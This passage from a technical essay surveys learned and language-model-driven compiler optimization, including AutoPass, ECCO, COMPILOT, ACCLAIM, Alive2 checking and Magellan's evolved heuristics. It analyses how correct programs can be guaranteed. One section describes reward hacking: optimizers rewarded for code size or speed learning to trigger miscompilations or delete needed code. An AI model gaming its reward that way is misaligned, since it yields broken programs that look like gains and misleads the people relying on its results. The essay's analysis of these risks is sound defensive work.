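2. It compiles the tests with a conservative standard sequence, so that the tests themselves are likely to be correct.
3. It links the two together and runs the result.
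4. It rejects the list if any compilation fails or any program crashes, which happens when a test fails.

PassListEval rejected 167,971 of 1,704,443 different pass lists, or 9.85%. That figure includes lists that only crashed the compiler and so produced no incorrect program. But its 164 small exercises can't cover every part of LLVM, so some accepted lists probably fail on other code.

The paper's own results show that code can be incorrect even when the compiler applies the model's list, though the paper suggests otherwise at one point. When the researchers evaluated LLM Compiler, they ran PassListEval on every list the model wrote and used `-Oz` if the list failed. They also compared the finished programs' output with that of versions built with a conservative standard sequence.

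CompilerGym can make a similar comparison for any program that runs. It also uses LLVM's sanitizers, which detect errors in a running program, such as reads outside an array. They help separate compiler bugs from bugs in the test program, since a program with undefined behaviour can produce a mismatch even when the compiler is correct.

CompilerGym's developers found another kind of fault by replaying sessions to check that the results matched. LLVM's `gvn-sink` pass sorted blocks of code by their memory addresses, which can differ between runs, so the same pass sequence could produce different output from the same program. Every version might still have been correct, but researchers could not have reproduced their results, so the developers removed the pass.

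A sequence of individually correct changes can also keep the compiler running forever. *IRFuzzer* (2024) reports that LLVM hung on one program because two optimizations kept undoing each other. As with inlining and eviction, the remedy is a hard limit, and CompilerGym has time limits for this purpose.

### When the reward favours a miscompilation

Training can make a policy favor pass sequences that trigger compiler bugs, which it would otherwise hit only by chance. If the reward is for smaller code, a faulty pass that deletes needed code gets a higher reward than a correct pass that keeps it. Rewarding speed has the same problem, because a program that skips part of its work finishes sooner.

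Suppose that the best correct sequence makes a program 7% smaller, and that one random sequence in 1,000 triggers a bug that deletes an essential 20%. Cummins and colleagues tried an average of 4,877 pass lists per program. With that many independent attempts, the chance of triggering the bug at least once is

1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁷⁷ ≈ 99%

The search would then almost certainly return the miscompiled program, because it would look far better than any other result. A bug that appears in 0.1% of random sequences would affect about 99% of the search's answers for that program. Reinforcement learning could learn to trigger the bug wherever similar code appears, because each success would make the choices that led to it more likely.

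A policy that could choose the `internalize` pass and was rewarded for shrinking one file at a time might empty a library file almost completely by making every function private and then deleting the unused ones. This would shrink the file more than any legitimate optimization could. The result would usually fail to link with the rest of the program, but the policy would still be rewarded because its reward depended only on file size.

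There seems to be no confirmed, published case of a trained policy that learned to exploit a compiler bug in this way. The nearest example is from Nobre and colleagues' random search, which made the matrix multiplication benchmark 2MM run 1.63 times as fast. The original program wrote a running total to memory on every iteration of its inner loop. The optimized version kept the total in a register and wrote it to memory once, at the end.

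This change is legal only if the output doesn't overlap in memory with the data that the loop reads. In 2MM it doesn't, and the results were correct. But Nobre and colleagues could not tell whether LLVM's analysis had established this or whether a bug had made LLVM skip the check and the results were correct by chance. Such a bug would produce incorrect results on another program. A search based on speed can't distinguish the two cases because the running time is the same in both.

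PassListEval rejected 9.85% of the lists. Each rejected list had produced the smallest output found in a search, and some may have done so by deleting code that the program needed. The researchers did not report how many random lists fail the same tests, so the figure doesn't show whether the search favoured faulty lists. PassListEval also uses its own 164 exercises to test each list, not the program for which the search chose it, so a list that miscompiled only that program would pass.

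One defence is to test each result before rewarding it. In a version of this, Nobre and colleagues checked every compiled benchmark with a small input during the search, then ran the fastest one on full-size inputs, including 30 random ones, and accepted it only if the output was correct. Such tests stop an optimizer from being rewarded for obvious failures, but they can still miss a bug, and an optimizer that tries thousands of sequences has many chances to trigger one that the tests miss.

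A smaller action set also makes testing easier. Engineers can't test 10⁹⁴ sequences, but if a policy can only pick one of a few complete sequences, as in Xie and colleagues' method, they can test each one on a large body of code before release, much as they test `-O3`.

### Language models that edit the pipeline

Newer systems let general language models choose passes. Because these models produce text, they can name a pass that doesn't exist or omit a bracket, so ordinary code has to turn their answer into a valid sequence. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language model agents to tune programs for speed. The agents read the program's IR and LLVM's remarks about optimizations it could not apply. They then propose changes to the `-O3` sequence and its settings, time the new program, and try again, for three rounds in total.

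Before running a proposed sequence, AutoPass repairs and checks it:

1. A script adds missing brackets.
2. If the model names a pass that doesn't exist, the script substitutes the most similar valid name. For example, `slp-vector` becomes `slp-vectorizer`.
3. AutoPass checks that the answer has the right format, that every pass the model changed belongs to the `-O3` set, and that every setting is within its permitted range.
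4. LLVM compiles the program and verifies the result.

AutoPass rejects any proposal that fails one of these checks. The substitution in the second step might pick an unintended pass, but as long as that pass is correct, this can affect only performance.

On average, AutoPass made programs about 4% faster than `-O3` on an Intel processor and about 12% faster on a small ARM computer. The system keeps the `-O3` version of a program whenever its own is slower, and these averages include those rollbacks. Without rollback, 6 of 31 programs in one benchmark collection ran slower than with `-O3` on the Intel machine, the worst at 78% of its `-O3` speed.

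In the first round on a sorting program, the model chose very aggressive loop unrolling and vectorization, which made the program 0.8% slower by more than doubling the misses in the processor's fastest cache. The agents used this feedback to choose milder settings, and by the third round the program was 2.8% faster than with `-O3`.

AutoPass's sequences stayed close to `-O3`, with an average similarity of 0.94 on the Intel machine, where 1 means the same passes in the same order. This probably makes them safer than random sequences, because most of their passes run in a familiar order. But LLVM's verification only checks that the IR is well formed, for example that no instruction uses a value before the program has calculated it, so a miscompiled program can easily pass. Li and colleagues don't describe comparing the tuned program's output with the original's, so a bug that made a program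 skip some of its work could count as a speedup.

*ECCO* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a genetic algorithm, which evolves pass sequences much as Stephenson and colleagues evolved priority functions. The model receives a fixed list of more than 100 passes and 56 numbers that describe the program. It must answer with a properly formatted list of pass names, and training rewards it for following the format.

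The model's answer is only a starting point. ECCO works out which categories of pass the model favoured, such as loop optimizations, and uses them to guide the genetic algorithm. When the algorithm changes a sequence, it picks pass *p* with probability

P(p) = ε / |V| + (1 − ε) × w(p) × b(p) / Z

Here |V| is the number of passes on the list, w(p) is the weight the model's answer gives to the category of pass p, and b(p) is p's average benefit on the training programs. Z scales the second term so that the probabilities sum to 1. ε sets how often the algorithm ignores the model and picks a pass uniformly at random, which lets it recover from a bad suggestion. The search can therefore eventually try any pass on the list, so the safety of the result depends on the list and not on the model.

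ECCO, which combines a 7-billion-parameter model with a genetic algorithm, reduced the estimated number of processor cycles by 24.44% compared with `-O3`. An ordinary genetic algorithm achieved 22.14%, so adding the model improved the reduction by 2.3 percentage points. Without the genetic algorithm, the model achieved 5.04% on its first attempt and 19.43% with the best of 32 attempts.

The model also generates explanations of its choices, but mistakes in them don't affect compilation because LLVM uses only the list of passes. In one published example, the log gave the `slsr` pass the full name of a different pass, `sroa`, and LLVM still ran `slsr`.

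The reward is a bigger concern because Pan and colleagues estimated cycles with `llvm-mca`, which analyzes machine code without running it, instead of timing the programs. A miscompilation that removed needed instructions would lower the estimate, and they describe no test that would catch it. ECCO would need to run the programs on test inputs to find such errors. AutoPass already runs every candidate to time it, so comparing its output with that of the `-O3` version would add little work.

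## Choosing transformations compared with writing code freely

In AutoPass and ECCO, the language model only names passes, and LLVM does the rewriting. A language model can instead write the new code itself, which allows changes that no existing pass can make, but the compiler then doesn't check whether those changes are legal. In *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of 159 papers on language models in compilers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that picks from a list of valid options is inherently safe but can't discover an optimization that isn't on the list. A third design lets the model write code freely, then runs a checker on that code before it becomes part of the finished program.

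### Three designs on one loop

PolyBench, a standard collection of small numerical programs, contains a longer version of this loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < rows; i++) {
    for (int c = 0; c < n; c++) {
        sum[c] = 0;
        for (int d = 0; d < n; d++)
            sum[c] += a[i][d] * m[d][c];
    }
    for (int e = 0; e < n; e++)
        a[i][e] = sum[e];
}
```

The code multiplies each row of `a` by the matrix `m`. It collects the results in `sum` and copies them into the row once they are all ready.

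*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) includes a language model's analysis of the original code. The model suggested fusing loops `c` and `e`, so that each result would go straight into the row, and running the outer loop's iterations in parallel on several processor cores. These are common optimizations, but both are wrong for this code as it stands.

Suppose a row holds 1 and 2 and every element of `m` is 1. The new row should be 3 and 3. The fused loop writes the first 3 over the 1 before it calculates the second result, which becomes 3 + 2 = 5. Running the outer loop in parallel fails because every iteration uses the same `sum` array, so two cores working on different rows would overwrite each other's results.

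What happens next depends on the design:

| Design | What the model emits | What must be correct | Result of a mistake | Optimizations within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | a command, such as "fuse `c` and `e`" | the legality check and the code that carries out the command | a rejected command or a slower program | those that the compiler's developers built in |
| Free writing | new source code, IR or assembly | the model's code | an incorrect program, unless a test catches it | anything the model can write |
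| Propose and check | new source code, IR or assembly | the checker | a rejected rewrite | those that the checker can verify |

### Selecting loop transformations with COMPILOT

Merouani and colleagues built a selection system called COMPILOT, which works on loops like this one. They used general-purpose language models without extra training, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash. A session goes as follows:

1. COMPILOT gives the model the loop, its running time and a list of permitted transformations. There are nine, including fusion, running a loop in parallel, swapping two nested loops and processing an array in small blocks.
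2. The model analyses the loop and proposes a sequence of transformations.
3. COMPILOT rejects the proposal if it is malformed or breaks a simple rule, for example by naming a loop that doesn't exist.
4. Tiramisu, a compiler that specializes in such loops, works out which iterations use values that others produce. It rejects the proposal if the new order would break one of these dependences.
5. If the proposal is legal, Tiramisu generates the new code and COMPILOT times it.
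6. The model learns the outcome and proposes something else, for up to 30 different proposals.

On 30 PolyBench programs with five input sizes each, a typical COMPILOT run made the programs 2.66 times as fast on average, and the best of five runs made them 3.54 times as fast. These figures aren't directly comparable with the few percent that AutoPass gained, because AutoPass had to beat `-O3`, while COMPILOT started from unoptimized loops and could spread their work over 48 threads.

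Pluto, an established optimizer for the same kind of loop, is a fairer comparison. Code from the best of five COMPILOT runs was on average 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's. The advantage fell to 1.78 times when the researchers let Pluto keep the original code wherever its own was slower. On the largest inputs, Pluto's code was faster.

The model achieved this even though 31.4% of its proposals were invalid and 32.5% were illegal. Only 36.1% ran. Nearly 60% of its first proposals were illegal. If Tiramisu's check is correct, none of these mistakes reached a finished program. They mostly wasted time, and an average session took about nine minutes.

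### When the same model writes the code

Merouani and colleagues also tried a version of COMPILOT in which the model rewrote the C code itself. Tiramisu's dependence check could not verify these rewrites, so the system ran each new program on PolyBench's default input and compared the output with the original's. Of the programs that passed this test and were faster than the original, 17.6% gave incorrect output when the researchers ran them again on random input.

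An incorrect program such as the fused loop can still pass a test. If the test input makes `m` the identity matrix, multiplying a row by `m` leaves the row unchanged, so the loop overwrites each element with the value it already had and the output is correct. A different matrix would expose the error. The random test used only one set of values, so the true failure rate may be higher than 17.6%.

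In this experiment, free writing's average speedup after 25 proposals was 14% to 16% lower than selection's, with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Free writing also used about 5.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), because an entire program is much longer than a command. Compiler researchers have already worked out most of the useful transformations for loops like these, so the extra freedom helped little.

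### How often model-written code is wrong

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko et al., 2026) states that language models that optimize code produce incorrect output 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. It cites *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), which tested models on 978 C++ programs. With a plain instruction and one attempt, 10.02% of Code Llama 13B's programs and 93.25% of GPT-4's passed every test. The range is therefore accurate, but it describes models from 2023.

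An error rate means little by itself, because a model that returned every program unchanged would pass every test. In the same experiments, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason about the optimization first, the share of programs it made at least 10% faster rose from 8.49% to 26.99%, while the share that passed the tests fell to 63.09%.

Later results vary just as much with the task. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gave models a C program with the assembly that GCC produces at `-O3`, and asked for faster assembly. Claude Opus 4 achieved the largest speedups of the 23 models tested, and its assembly passed the tests 51.5% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

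Wei and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if the new program failed any test and the speedup otherwise. The model's pass rate rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and its programs ran 1.46 times as fast as GCC's on average, counting each failure as no change. But the tests executed only 87.3% of the branches on average, so a mistake in one of the other branches would not have affected the reward or the pass rate.

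*Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) compares 29 models on optimizations that compilers do not make. The highest rate of correct output was 90%, and the highest rate of correct output that also contained the intended optimization was 70%. Some models described an optimization in their plan but left it out of the code, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence of what a rewrite does.

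Recent models still make many mistakes when writing new programs, which is a different task from optimizing existing ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the leading closed models solved 67% to 70% of recent programming-contest problems on the first attempt. Across 13 models, those that solved more problems also wrote cleaner and more secure code, but it was hardly any faster.

The lowest error rate comes from *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol identified the intended optimization in 570 responses. All 570 rewrites compiled, and one failed the tests. At the same error rate, a compiler that used the model to rewrite 10,000 functions would break about 18 of them.

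### Mixing compiler steps with model-written steps

Mikek and colleagues combine both approaches in a system called ACCLAIM. A guiding language model has six tools. Three are parts of the Clang compiler, which translate C into LLVM IR, optimize the IR, and turn it into assembly. The other three are language model agents that rewrite the program as C, IR or assembly. The guiding model can call these tools in any order and return to an earlier version if the results are poor.

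The researchers illustrate the idea with a program that counts the 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to `k`:

```c
for (int i = 1; i <= k; i++) {
    int x = i;
    while (x > 0) {
        total += x & 1;
        x >>= 1;
    }
}
```

A model working on the IR replaced the inner loop with LLVM's built-in operation for counting bits, a change LLVM had not made on its own. LLVM's vectorizer then changed the outer loop to handle eight numbers per iteration.

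The refinement proof shows what guarantee remains. Suppose that the compiler turns p₀ into p₁, a model rewrites p₁ as p₂, and the compiler turns p₂ into p₃. If the compiler is correct, then

p₁ ⊑ p₀ and p₃ ⊑ p₂

Each compiler step keeps its own guarantee, but p₃ ⊑ p₀ is not guaranteed because it also depends on p₂ ⊑ p₁, which has only been tested. If the model made a mistake in p₂, the compiler will preserve it in p₃. If the model introduced undefined behaviour, later passes may change what the program does, so p₃ could fail even if p₂ passes its tests.

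In ACCLAIM, another language model writes a script that generates test inputs. Each rewrite has to match the original program's output on 15 of them, ten chosen to probe correctness and five to measure speed. About 51% of the rewrites passed, and ACCLAIM discarded the rest. Merouani and colleagues' second test suggests that some of the accepted programs may be wrong too. Mikek and colleagues acknowledge that testing can miss errors and suggest replacing the testing agent with one that verifies each rewrite.

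With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ACCLAIM made 100 contest programs run 1.25 times as fast on average as Clang's `-O3` did. One program, which searches for a path through a grid, ran 1,384 times as fast. Without it, the average would be about 1.16. A simpler version that rewrote only the C source averaged 1.18, and its median speedup was 1.12, compared with 1.10 for ACCLAIM. The evidence that rewriting at more than one level helps therefore comes from a few exceptional programs.

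### Checking each rewrite with Alive2

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, put a formal checker where ACCLAIM has tests. Their system performs lazification, which delays calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. Consider this call:

```c
log_event(verbose, summarize(data));
```

If `log_event` uses the summary only when `verbose` is true, most calls to `summarize` may be wasted. Lazification instead passes `log_event` a small piece of code that produces the summary only when needed. The delay adds overhead, so lazification is worthwhile if the program rarely needs the summary. It is illegal if `summarize` also does something the program relies on, such as printing a message.

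The researchers trained a language model on the output of Wyvern, an existing lazification tool. The training set had 2,307 functions from eight C libraries, and Wyvern had changed 615 of them. The model takes a function's IR and generates a new version. Alive2, a successor to Alive, then uses a solver to check whether the new version refines the old one. If the check fails, the model receives the error and generates another version. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) also uses Alive2.

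In LLVM's collection of test programs, 19 failed at first. All passed after two to nine rounds of correction, and the researchers observed no incorrect results among the accepted programs. However, 17 of the 19 failures were only malformed IR, which LLVM would have rejected anyway. The experiment therefore shows that the model can repair its syntax, but only weakly tests how well the checker catches errors in meaning.

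The checker also did not improve speed. On average, the programs took 97% longer to run than those Wyvern optimized, and only 9.8% ran at least as fast. The model tended to apply lazification in fewer places than Wyvern and never in more.

### What a checker can decide

This design is the arrangement Leroy called Comp″, in which the compiler uses a rewrite if the validator accepts it and keeps the original otherwise. Leroy showed that it fully restores the guarantee if the validator never accepts an incorrect rewrite. Alive2 does not meet that condition, because it is a bounded checker and follows loops for only a limited number of iterations.

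Suppose a model rewrites the matrix loop with a local copy of `sum` that has room for only 64 numbers. The new code is correct as long as `n` is at most 64, so a checker that follows four iterations of each loop would accept it. But in PolyBench's largest version of the program, `n` is 270, and the new code would write past the end of the array. Following every iteration would be impractical, because a single row needs 270 × 270 = 72,900 multiplications and that version has 55,000 rows.

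Some rewrites are outside the scope of Alive2, which compares one function with its replacement. Lazification, for example, usually changes both a function and the code that calls it. Singh and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. They also don't report how many checks were inconclusive.

A solver can also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. If the compiler then accepts the rewrite because the solver found no counterexample, it is again relying on the model to have preserved the program's meaning.

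Checking works better when the question is narrow. For example, VeriLocc's solver only had to check a register assignment against a short list of rules, which is much easier than checking whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

Language models may be able to extend what a checker can decide. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Trivet, in which a model writes parts of a proof that one piece of LLVM IR refines another. Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, checks the proof, and the model uses Lean's error messages to repair it. Such a proof can use induction to cover any number of loop iterations. Because Lean rejects incorrect proofs, the model does not have to be trusted, but Lean and the formal description of LLVM's IR do.

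### What a fixed action set leaves out

A model that only selects transformations can't use a fact that the compiler can't prove. Suppose every caller of the matrix loop passes a diagonal matrix, in which all elements off the diagonal are zero. Each result then needs one multiplication instead of `n`, so a row of 270 numbers needs 270 multiplications instead of 72,900. The compiler treats the matrix as an ordinary array of numbers, so its code has to work for any values. A language model might find the fact in the documentation or in the code that builds the matrix.

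Jiang and colleagues tested how well language models find and use such facts. They wrote 100 small C and C++ cases and took another 20 from six scientific computing projects. The cases involve three kinds of knowledge:

- Facts about memory and values, for example that two arrays never overlap.
- Facts about a data structure as a whole, for example that a list is always sorted.
- Equivalent ways to do a calculation, for example that several loops together compute running totals.

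Each case has a reference solution that uses the fact. To qualify, the solution had to pass all tests and run at least 5% faster than the best result from the compiler, which could also optimize across files and use profiles. The models saw the program and related material such as callers and documentation, but not the solution or the tests. Five models each answered every case five times, for a total of 3,000 responses:

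| Model | Correct rewrites | Correct and at least 5% faster | Cases solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.7% | 5.0% | 20.8% |

The strongest models can find optimizations that a compiler misses. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct rewrites had a median speedup of 2.10 times, although many fell short of the reference solution.

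The gains were much smaller on real code. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 86.6% on synthetic cases to 67.0% on cases from real projects. Across the five models, the median speedup of correct rewrites ranged from 1.95 to 7.29 times on synthetic cases but only from 1.04 to 1.29 times on real ones. Jiang and colleagues chose only cases where a better version was known to exist, so their results don't show how often ordinary programs can be improved this way.

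Some of the speedups COMPILOT misses are due more to the size of its list of transformations than to the restriction of choosing from a list. It achieved almost no speedup on several PolyBench programs, including one for Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. The researchers suspect that those programs need transformations outside the list of nine, such as splitting one loop into two. Pluto has a larger set and beat COMPILOT on the Cholesky program. In the matrix loop, a compiler could safely run the outer loop in parallel if it first gave each core its own copy of `sum`. Developers can add transformations like these if they also write the legality checks.

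Run-time tests can also allow the action set to include some transformations that rely on facts the compiler cannot prove. The compiler could insert code that checks once whether `m` is diagonal, then runs a fast loop if it is and the original loop otherwise. (With floating-point numbers, the code would also have to allow for infinite values.) If the model wrongly guesses that the matrix is diagonal, the program loses a little time on the test but still gives the right answer. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark accepts solutions that use such a test when the program does not guarantee the fact being tested.

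New algorithms are harder to accommodate. In the bit-counting example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also rewrote the C source so that it no longer visits every number. For each binary digit, the new code directly calculates how many of the numbers from 1 to `k` have a 1 in that position. If `k` is 5, the totals for the three digits are 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 7. For a `k` of one million, the new loop runs about 20 times instead of a million times.

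A compiler's developers could hardly list every algorithm that might replace another, and a run-time test can't establish that two algorithms always agree without also doing the slow calculation. A bounded checker could confirm the new code only for small values of `k`, so a full guarantee would need a proof by induction. ACCLAIM's 1,384-fold speedup came mostly from less radical changes to the C source, such as allocating memory for the whole grid at once instead of row by row. The only evidence that the resulting program is correct is that it passed its tests.

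## Models that write the heuristic or judge legality

Language models can also write code for the compiler, where a mistake can affect every program the compiler builds. Researchers have tried using models to write a heuristic, judge legality, and write entire passes. Each design risks violating different conditions of the refinement proof.

### How Magellan evolves a heuristic

Magellan, the project by Chen and colleagues whose inlining heuristic roughly matched MLGO's neural network, uses Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that combines a language model with evolutionary search. It works in a loop:

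1. Engineers mark the part of an LLVM source file that the language model may edit. For inlining, this part starts as a heuristic that never inlines anything.
2. The model writes new C++ code for the marked part and turns numbers such as thresholds into adjustable settings.
3. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with the new code, compiles a benchmark program, and measures its size or speed.
4. In some experiments, a separate tuning program tries different values for the settings.
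5. AlphaEvolve picks promising versions based on their scores, and the model modifies them.

Chen and colleagues tried two versions of inlining to reduce code size. In one, the evolved code received 38 numbers describing the call, much as MLGO's network does. In the other, it received the call itself as an LLVM object, through which it could reach the rest of the compilation unit.

| Decision | Benchmark | Result compared with LLVM's heuristic |
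|---|---|---|
| Inlining for size, using 38 numbers | Google search application | 4.27% smaller |
| Inlining for size, with access to the IR | Google search application | 5.23% smaller |
| Inlining for speed | Clang | 0.61% faster |
| Order in which the register allocator handles live ranges | Google search workload | 0.15% slower |

Each size result took a day and a half of searching. With the tuning program, Magellan passed 5% in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

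The speed result was harder to get. Gemini 2.5 Pro's heuristics stopped improving at 2.4% slower than LLVM's, and Gemini 3 Pro never beat LLVM's when it started from scratch. It reached a 0.61% speedup over LLVM's only when it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempt. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for this figure, so it is weak evidence of a real gain.

In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured speed more carefully when they used Magellan to improve code layout, the order in which blocks of machine code are stored in the finished program. They ran each candidate ten times on tightly controlled machines, where results varied by no more than 0.04%. The new layout made Clang 1.6% faster than the best existing method did, and a separately tuned version made Google's Search workload 0.23% faster. Magellan achieved this mainly by changing three numbers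 and the order in which the layout tool sorts groups of blocks.

### Code with access to the compiler

According to Chen and colleagues, any evolved policy that builds successfully leaves the compiler's output correct, because LLVM checks legality before it runs the policy. This would follow from the refinement proof if the policy were isolated from the rest of the compiler, but the policy is C++ code inside the compiler and can read and write anything the compiler can.

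The evolved code receives the call in a form that it can modify, so a single line could change the program:

```cpp
CB.setArgOperand(0, Constant::getNullValue(CB.getArgOperand(0)->getType()));
```

`CB` is the call under consideration, and this line replaces its first argument with zero. In the first section's example, `scale(x, 0)` would become `scale(0, 0)`, and `f` would return 1 for every `x`. The legality check would not catch the change, because it has already run and only determines whether LLVM may inline the call.

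The two policies in the paper only read the program. A search that rewards small programs could still select a line like this one, because constant arguments let later passes delete code. Chen and colleagues describe measuring size and speed, but they don't describe testing whether the compiled programs still work. Their speed benchmark does run Clang, which would probably crash if the policy had damaged it badly.

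Which code the model may edit also matters. In the speed version, a fixed function handles `noinline` marks, recursive calls and LLVM's legality check before it calls the evolved code. In the size version, the model may edit the whole function that returns the decision to the inliner. The published code for that function checks the programmer's marks but never calls LLVM's legality check, so the check must happen somewhere else if the paper's description is right. If nothing else called it, legality would be at risk as well as containment, because the policy could approve an illegal inlining, such as inlining a function that reads a variable number of arguments from its own call.

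Chen and colleagues suggest adding the generated code to the compiler as if an engineer had written it, and LLVM's *Toward Evolvable Compilers* (2025) mentions plans to contribute the heuristics to LLVM and to XLA, a compiler for machine learning. This is reasonable, since hand-written heuristics have the same access to the compiler and engineers review them too. The evolved size policy is only 143 lines long, although Chen and colleagues warn that a policy with more than one goal might be longer.

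Reviewers can still miss mistakes. The size policy lowers its threshold for functions that the programmer wants to keep small:

```cpp
CurrentThreshold = std::max(0U, CurrentThreshold - CONSERVATIVE_INLINE_PENALTY);
```

The call to `max` is meant to stop the threshold from going below zero. But the numbers are unsigned, so a subtraction that should give −5 wraps around to 4,294,967,291, and `max` keeps that value. The published policy subtracts 20 from 25, so it doesn't trigger the bug. If an engineer raised the penalty to 30 to make the policy more cautious, the policy would instead approve some of these functions whatever their size. As long as the legality check is separate, such a mistake can only make programs larger or slower.

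### What containment would take

A fixed network like MLGO's can only return a number. To contain model-written code as tightly, engineers would have to restrict what it can access in the program being compiled, what language it can be written in, and how long it can run.

Marking the call as `const` in C++ does not reliably stop the code from changing it, because the code can remove the mark. LLVM's function for finding the callee also returns a modifiable object even when the call is `const`. Passing only numbers would be safer, but in Magellan's experiment, the version that received only numbers saved about one percentage point less than the version with access to the IR.

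C++ code can create arbitrary pointers, so even a C++ policy that receives only numbers can write to the compiler's memory. The policy therefore needs a language without arbitrary pointers. Both of Magellan's published inlining policies mostly count instructions, look up properties of functions, and add bonuses and penalties. A small language with arithmetic, comparisons, loops over instructions and a fixed list of read-only queries would be enough for this.

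Another option is to run the policy in a separate process, so that the operating system protects the compiler's memory. LLVM already does this in a training mode where the compiler waits for a separate program's decision. LLVM's *Document custom builds* (2025) describes how the two programs exchange data through a pair of files, for both inlining and register eviction.

An evolved policy's running time can depend on the program being compiled, while a network's is fixed. Magellan's size policy goes through all of the callee's instructions each time it considers an ordinary call, so a function with 10,000 instructions and 1,000 calls to it takes 10 million steps. A time limit would stop a slow policy, but the same file might then compile differently on a busy machine. A limit on the number of steps avoids this problem. For example, the compiler could stop the policy after 100,000 steps and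 leave the call as it is.

The compiler also still needs its hard limit on growth. In the earlier chain from `f0` to `f30`, Magellan's size policy would put 128 copies of the body of `f0` into `f7`, but would not inline the calls in `f8` because `f7` exceeds one of the policy's thresholds. The model chose that threshold, and the next version of the policy might not have one.

### Predicting whether a transformation is legal

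Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, trained a model to do the work of the legality check. They worked with loop transformations in Tiramisu, the compiler whose exact dependence checks COMPILOT relies on. This loop shows what such a check has to establish:

```c
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    for (int j = 0; j < n - 1; j++)
        a[i][j] = a[i - 1][j + 1];
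```

The iteration with `i` = 2 and `j` = 3 reads `a[1][4]`, which the iteration with `i` = 1 and `j` = 4 wrote earlier. Swapping the two loops is illegal because every iteration with `j` = 3 would then run before any with `j` = 4, and the program would read the element before writing it.

An exact check has to rule out every conflict of this kind, even after a long sequence of transformations. Tiwari and colleagues say the algorithms for this have exponential complexity. Training their reinforcement learning agent can involve tens of millions of transformations over several weeks, and the checks took about 30% of the training time.

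Their model receives a description of the loops, the memory they use and the proposed transformations, and predicts whether the whole sequence is legal. It is about ten times as fast as the exact check on average. The researchers trained it on 5.8 million examples from randomly generated programs, labeled by the exact check, and tested it on another 1.21 million. Of the sequences it accepted, 92% were legal, and it accepted 90% of the legal ones. Given the mix of examples in the test, it must have accepted about 9% of the illegal sequences.

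The researchers then trained three agents for 24 hours each, using the exact check, the model, or a coin toss to judge legality. They tested the agents on PolyBench:

| Legality during training | Training steps | Speedup relative to the first agent's | Illegal transformations tried in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 638,000 | 1.00 | 708 |
| Learned model | 1,182,000 | 0.96 | 884 |
| Coin toss | not reported | 0.62 | 1,263 |

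The agent trained with the model completed nearly twice as many steps but produced slightly slower programs. Its clearest advantage was lower average processor use, which fell from nearly 100% to below 20%. The experiment used only about 25,000 training programs, so longer training might give a different result.

Tiwari and colleagues use the model only in training and keep the exact check for the finished agent. Wrong predictions can train the agent to propose illegal transformations. This wastes time, but the exact check rejects those transformations, so the guarantee is as strong as before.

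A shipped compiler that relied on the model alone would not have a sound legality check. Suppose the model had a false-accept rate of 1%, meaning here that 1% of the steps it accepts are illegal. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal step in 50 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

On the researchers' test set, 8% of the sequences the model accepted were illegal. At that rate, a program with 50 separately optimized loops would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one illegal transformation. To keep that chance below 1%, the model could wrongly accept no more than about one in every 5,000 sequences it accepts.

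The true risk could be higher, because the errors may depend on the policy's choices. A policy rewarded for speed may learn to propose illegal transformations that the model accepts, just as it could learn to trigger compiler bugs. In the experiment, the agent trained with the coin toss earned about as much reward as the one trained with the exact check, but did far worse on PolyBench. The researchers think the coin-toss agent sometimes benefited from very profitable transformations regardless of whether they were legal.

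A compiler could still use the model as a first filter. Suppose a search considers 1,000 sequences, half of them illegal. The model would accept about 450 of the legal ones and 45 of the illegal ones, so the exact check would examine only 495 sequences and reject the 45. The compiler would lose 50 legal options, which could make the program slower but could not break it.

### Passes written by a language model

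The most responsibility shifts to a model when it writes an entire pass. *PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset and benchmark for this task, built from neural networks written in PyTorch. A compiler represents such a network as a graph of operations and can often make it faster by fusing several operations into one kernel, a program that runs on a GPU. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, does this well for common combinations but less well for unusual ones.

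Each new pass has a matcher, which finds a particular pattern of operations in the graph, and a rewriter, which replaces that pattern with something faster. In the terms of the refinement proof, the matcher is the legality check and the rewriter is the transformation. The model writes both, so neither is automatically sound.

Liu and colleagues call a pass valid if, for every input x,

err(f(x), f′(x)) ≤ t

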